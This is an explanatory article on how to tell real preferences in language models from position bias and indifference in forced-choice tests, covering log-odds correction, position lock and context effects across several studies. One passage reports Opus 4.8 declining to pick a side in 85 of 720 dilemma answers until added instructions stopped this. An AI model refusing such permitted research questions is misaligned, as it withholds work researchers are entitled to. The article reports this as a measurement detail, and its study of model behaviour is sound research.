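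Among the models already in use, the closest comparison is with Qwen3.8-27B, which had no position bias by Lukassen and colleagues' standard when it judged by writing text. Two of the biased decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B with further training and almost the same architecture, which suggests that the further training brought the bias back. But the decision models also give no explanation before the verdict, receive the question in a different form and produce their answer through a different output, and Lukassen and colleagues leave open which of these differences is responsible. One check would be to ask Qwen3.8-27B for a verdict without an explanation and read off its probabilities for the two answers. If the position bias appeared, the missing explanation would be the likelier cause; otherwise, the further training or the new output would be.

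## When a choice shows a preference

A model that picks tea over coffee may be responding to something about tea, or only to its being listed first. On a minimal definition, the model prefers tea if it keeps choosing tea when the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question change. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of tasks. Neither definition requires the model to be conscious or to enjoy anything. A pattern of choices that hasn't been shown to persist through such changes to the prompt is an apparent preference, since it may come from how the prompt is arranged.

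### The argument from order

Evidence that a model's choices depend on order suggests a short argument:

1. A preference between two options depends on what the options are.
2. This model's choice changes when the options swap places.
3. Therefore the choice doesn't express a preference.

The first premise doesn't hold for lists whose order carries information. If a user lists holiday plans from favourite to least favourite, a model that picks the first one is using what she told it. A tendency to pick the first item could also count as a preference in its own right, and *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures it alongside other preferences. But that tendency is no evidence about whether the model likes tea, so the premise holds when the order is random.

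Swapping the order of two options once isn't enough to show that order affects a model's choice, because the model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Order can also change how often a model picks an option without changing which one it favours. If a model choosing between tea and another drink picks tea 90 per cent of the time when tea comes first and 70 per cent when tea comes second, it favours tea in both orders.

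Even when both premises are true, the conclusion covers only that choice. It doesn't follow that the model has no preference between the drinks. The model may prefer tea but have a stronger bias towards the first option, so that it picks whichever drink is listed first. Or it may value the two drinks equally but still have to name one.

### Always "A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models which choose by position are usually indifferent. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which one the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put each question in both orders, usually several times, and combined the answers. They then looked for a set of utilities, or values, that would predict the choices:

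$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ turns the difference between two outcomes' averages into the probability of choosing one over the other, which is 0.5 when the averages are equal. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the choices come close to a single consistent ranking.

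On some pairs, a model gave the same letter whichever order the options appeared in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" then, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues regard this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, which the utility formula treats as a tie.

The researchers' clearest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. With $3,000 on offer, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Its choices therefore followed the content when the difference in value was large enough. Across many models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices markedly better when the researchers averaged the two orders.

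Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models, although the leading models of the time still showed some. They infer this from how confidently each model chose after they combined its answers from both orders. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it counts as unsure, and more capable models were unsure less often.

If models use a letter to express indifference, they should choose a neutral answer when one is available, and they often do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer that they had an equal preference or that the choice depends. The models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives from different countries. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on a four-point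 scale without a neutral option, but consistently rated the lives equally on a five-point scale that had one.

This partly supports the indifference hypothesis, but it also raises doubts about rankings based on forced choices. A neutral answer is hard to interpret too. "It depends" doesn't mean that two options are equally good, and a developer may have trained a model to avoid ranking nationalities, regardless of what it would choose if forced to.

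### When always answering "B" looks like balance

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that averaging over both orders of the options can't distinguish a balanced model from one that ignores the options. They wrote 18 dilemmas that no rule settles, such as consistency against mercy or tradition against innovation. They gave these to nine models in Korean and asked for a single letter as the answer. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order.

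A common way to summarise such data is an index of how firmly a model takes sides:

$$\text{extremity} = \text{average over dilemmas of } 2\,\lvert P - 0.5 \rvert$$

Here $P$ is the share of answers that favour one side, after combining both orders. The index is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so its $P$ was 0.50, the same as for a model that had weighed the two sides and found them equal. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped, and took the same side 93 per cent of the time.

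Won and colleagues use the term position lock for a model giving the same answer letter regardless of which option it labels. They counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders of the options. With the software they first used, Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and had an extremity of 0.06, while GPT-5.5 was locked on none and had an extremity of 0.95. Judged by extremity alone, DeepSeek would have seemed the most even-handed of the nine models, although it answered "B" 95 per cent of the time.

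Some dilemmas will look locked by chance. Suppose a model has no leaning at all and draws its letter like a coin toss. In 20 answers, the chance of an exact tie is 0.176, so each letter has a 0.412 chance of being in the majority. The same letter wins in both orders with probability

$$2 \times 0.412^2 = 0.339$$

which is about 6 dilemmas in 18. Eleven locked dilemmas are clearly more than that, but Claude Sonnet 5's nine are not, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

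The lock also depended on how they reached the model. The table follows Opus 4.8 through three arrangements:

| How the researchers ran Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas | Share locked | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's command-line program, reasoning off | 11 of 18 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Direct programming interface, reasoning off | 7 of 18 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Direct programming interface, reasoning allowed | 4 of 18 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

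The first two rows differ only in the client, the software that passes the prompt to the model. Changing the client almost doubled the extremity and released four dilemmas. Reasoning was off in both rows, so it can't explain the difference. Allowing reasoning released three more dilemmas but barely changed the extremity.

The evidence for an effect of reasoning is weaker than it appears from the table. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used reasoning in only 127 of 720 answers, and never on nine of the dilemmas. Seven locked dilemmas is also close to the number expected by chance from a model with no leanings, so there was little established lock for reasoning to remove. DeepSeek changed more, with locked dilemmas falling from 18 to 4 and extremity rising from 0.06 to 0.63, but its client changed at the same time as its reasoning setting.

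The client's effect is probably related to the instructions that such programs add to a prompt. When Won and colleagues added a typical agent's instructions to Opus 4.8 through the direct interface, the model's probability of taking a given side moved by 0.17 on average. The instructions also ended its refusals. Without them, it had declined to choose in 85 of 720 answers. In an earlier run, for instance, it had objected that a single-letter answer would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. However, the added instructions didn't reproduce the pattern of choices seen through Anthropic's program, so the specific cause of that pattern remains unknown.

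Won and colleagues argue that the first reading measured the model's tendency to answer "B". They don't regard the later readings as its true values. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that Opus 4.8 really was indifferent on the locked dilemmas when it ran inside Anthropic's program. But then its indifference would depend on the client, so a report that Opus 4.8 has no view on these dilemmas would still be wrong.

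### A model with two numbers

A small mathematical model shows how averaging can hide a preference. Let $u$ be the content gap, which is how strongly the model leans towards one option because of what it is. Let $a$ be the position pull, which helps whichever option comes first. The chance that the model chooses the option is then

$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u+a)}}, \qquad P_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-a)}}$$

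depending on where the option stands. A negative $a$ describes a model that favours the second place. If the letters always go in the same order, $a$ also includes any liking for a letter.

| Content gap $u$ | Position pull $a$ | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
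| 1 | 6 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.87 |

The second and fourth rows have the same content gap. Without a position pull, the model chooses the option 73 per cent of the time, a preference any experimenter would notice. With a pull of 6, the average is 50 per cent. Averaging removes the advantage of first place, but it also removes almost all sign of the preference from the result.

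Reporting the two orders separately exposes the lock, since no balanced model would produce 0.999 and 0.007. But it doesn't easily reveal the underlying preference. With the option in second place, the third and fourth rows differ by only half a percentage point, and 20 answers in each order would usually look the same for both rows. In 1,000 answers with the option in second place, the model would choose it about twice if $u$ were 0 and seven times if $u$ were 1.

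An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities needs only one run in each order. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the correction for AI judges into simple averaging, because the log-odds are $u+a$ in first place and $u-a$ in second. In the fourth row they are 7 and −5. Half their sum is 1, the content gap, and half their difference is 6, the position pull. The experimenter has to convert to log-odds before averaging, because averaging the probabilities loses the preference.

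In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) apply this correction to investment choices. They asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk, and to reply with one letter. To measure the position pull, they sometimes made the two portfolios identical. Nine of the twelve models then put nearly all their probability on one letter. But when the portfolios differed, the corrected log-odds of the open models closely followed a simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk. For Gemma 4 31B, which had one of the strongest position pulls, the formula explained 98 per cent of the variation.

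When there was nothing to choose between, most models fell back on one letter, as Mazeika and colleagues would expect under the indifference hypothesis. But falling back on one letter doesn't show that a model is indifferent. It may still prefer the content of one option, but less strongly than it favors a position.

The same goes for the evidence in *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o's answers about the car are consistent with a position bias that outweighs the small difference between the options at $3,000 but not the large difference at $10,000. Any steady position bias would produce a better fit after averaging, whether or not the model uses position to express anything.

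The decline of order effects with scale also has two possible explanations. Larger models might have fewer ties, or their content gaps might have grown faster than their position pulls. The results from Buchanan and Foster's open models support the second explanation. In this table, an index of 1 means the model treats two identical portfolios equally, and 0 means it puts all the probability on one letter. Content sensitivity is the change in log-odds per unit of fitted utility, where one unit is roughly one percentage point of expected return.

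| Model | Index for identical portfolios | Content sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.162 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.311 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 1.482 |

In each pair, the larger model is more sensitive to content and more biased when the options are identical. So in larger models, order effects could be rarer in everyday comparisons but stronger where they still occur. This evidence comes from only three pairs, and the two Gemma models are from different generations.

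The corrected log-odds moved smoothly as Buchanan and Foster gradually changed one portfolio into another. This also favours a pull towards a position over a special signal for ties, because a model that recognised a tie and switched to a fixed letter would be more likely to show a jump. The evidence is limited to one-letter answers about investments and doesn't cover models that reason before answering.

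### Why position matters most between close options

Buchanan and Foster found that the bias emerged between identical or nearly identical portfolios. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found the same pattern in Laya, a small model that scores each option and writes no text. Reordering the options changed Laya's answer to 54 per cent of the questions in its least confident third and 8 per cent in its most confident third. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI judges depend most on position when two answers are similar in quality.

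A constant pull toward the first position is enough to make order matter more when the content gap between the options is small. With a pull of 1 in log-odds and no content gap, the model chooses an option 73 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second, a difference of 46 points. With a content gap of 4 in that option's favour, the figures are 99 and 95 per cent, a difference of only 4 points.

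"Close" here means close compared with the pull. If the pull is 6, a model can still lock onto the same position in both orders when the content gap is 5, although without the pull it would choose the better option 99 per cent of the time. An order effect therefore shows that the options are nearly equal only if the pull is known to be small. Buchanan and Foster are right that a bias between identical portfolios does no economic harm, since the investor ends up with the same one either way, but a pull that strong could also decide between different portfolios for a user who asks only once.

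In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported an "AI–AI bias", in which language models prefer product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries written by a language model to ones written by people. They showed the models each pair in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-examined the 27 sets of choices for which the records include position. In the median set, the model chose the same position in both orders for 40 per cent of the pairs, so position decided those choices. The share ranged from 8 to 84 per cent across the sets.

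Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63 per cent of the time, but position decided 72 per cent of the pairs. Those pairs count as half a win for each side, so they account for 36 of the 63 points. The other 27 points come from the remaining 28 per cent of pairs, so Llama chose its own text in almost all of them. Its overall rate was about 20 points below the average for other models that judged the same descriptions, but its rate among pairs decided by content was 2 points above the average.

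Żatuchin confirms the main finding that models favour model-written text, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. Counterbalancing had kept position from creating a false preference, but in some cases it had made a real preference look much weaker. The pairs decided by content aren't a fair sample, because they are the ones with large differences in content, so Llama's near-unanimous choice in those pairs doesn't show how it would have chosen in the position-locked pairs if position had no effect.

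### Telling preference, indifference and lock apart

An experimenter can separate these possibilities with a few simple checks, starting with the results for each order as well as the average. In *Maya a1*, reordering changed Laya's answer to a quarter of the questions, but accuracy averaged over all orders barely showed this. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items alongside any measure of how firmly a model chooses, and comparing that share with the level expected by chance.

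Giving a model identical options measures the effect of position directly, because the options don't differ in content. Laya's developers found that its scores for five identical options differed by as much as 3.59, enough to make the best-placed copy about 36 times as likely as the worst-placed. The effect may vary between kinds of question, so the identical options should resemble the real ones. Choices can also depend on which other options are offered. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed the odds between the original two.

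Changing the labels, as in the multiple-choice tests, separates a bias toward a letter from a bias toward a position. Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and GPT-4o's fitted utilities hardly changed. They normally averaged over both orders, so this shows that the overall ranking was stable under new labels, but individual choices may still have changed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) checked individual answers from 30 models about short-term and long-term options. When the time horizon made the choice clear, most models gave nearly the same answers whether the options were labelled a and b or x and y. In several model families, answers were less stable under new labels at the horizons where the order of the options mattered most.

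Varying the gap in value between two options can reveal a hidden preference even when the experimenter sees only the letters the model chooses. The experimenter puts each option in second place in turn and improves it until the model chooses it. If the content gap is 1 unit and the pull towards first place is 6, the favoured option needs an improvement of 5 units and the other needs 7. Half the difference between these improvements is the content gap, and half their sum is the pull. If both options need the same improvement, the model is indifferent between them as they stand.

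For GPT-4o and the car, this would mean finding two amounts of money. Suppose GPT-4o chooses the money when it is listed second only if the amount is at least $8,000, and chooses the car when it is listed second only if the amount is at most $1,500. If the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, the balance point is the square root of 1,500 × 8,000, or about $3,500. At $3,000, GPT-4o would then slightly prefer the car, although it answers "A" in both orders.

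| Test | Clear preference | Indifference | Preference hidden by a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the options | Same option both times | Same place both times, or an even split | Same place both times |
| Take half the sum of the two log-odds | Far from zero | Close to zero | Not zero, but smaller than the pull |
| Improve each option from second place | One wins without improvement | Both need the same improvement | One needs less than the other |

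Each trial should start in a new chat, so that earlier answers can't influence it. Repeating the same prompt shows how much the answers vary by themselves. Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11 per cent of the time in one run of a test and 49 per cent in another run of the same test on the same day. The experimenter should also record the client, the instructions it adds and the reasoning setting.

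With many pairs, researchers can estimate the position pull along with the preferences. Wang and colleagues did this for 20 models that had to choose one of two tasks and then carry it out. Their formula is the two-number model with the same $a$ for all pairs, and it uses one score per task and one position term per model. Several models had large position terms. After correcting for position, models still preferred explaining a concept to making an ethical judgement, and the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. The method would give misleading results if the pull differed greatly between pairs.

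### Preferences that depend on the context

A choice that passes all these checks in one setting can still change in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on several traits in different deployment contexts, including news. Rewording the question significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9 per cent of cases, while changing the context did so in 35.6 per cent. The overall rankings remained similar, with an average correlation of 0.985 between wordings and, for the more subjective traits, 0.924 between contexts.

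There is a good case for calling such context-bound choices preferences. Someone who prefers coffee in the morning and wine in the evening still has preferences about drinks. If a model acting as a news editor favours one option under every order, label and wording, its choice in that role follows the content. Similarly, Won and colleagues consider a locked reading invalid, but accept that readings which follow content may be valid and still depend on the conditions of the test.

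A preference should help predict what a model will do next, so a choice that appears only under certain instructions may reflect those instructions rather than a preference. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* reports that the prompt can activate or suppress each of the preferences it measured. A researcher who tried enough prompts could find one that produces almost any preference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points across eight scenarios, while other models' preferences barely changed.

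When a model's choice changes with the context, the best way to decide whether it shows a preference seems to be to check whether the context gives a reason for the change. A model that advises a retired couple to take less risk than a young investor changes its choice because the right choice has changed, and a single rule could describe its preference in both cases. Opus 4.8 took different sides on some of the dilemmas when only the client changed, and no sensible rule about mercy or tradition would depend on the client. The investment advice therefore shows a preference that the model holds across contexts, but for those dilemmas we can report only what the model chose through a particular client.

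The preferences a model shows in its choices can also fail to affect how it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices, so the rankings were highly consistent, but the study found a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences, with no reliable effect. If a model ranks outcomes consistently but works no harder for the ones it ranks higher, it is unclear how much the ranking means.
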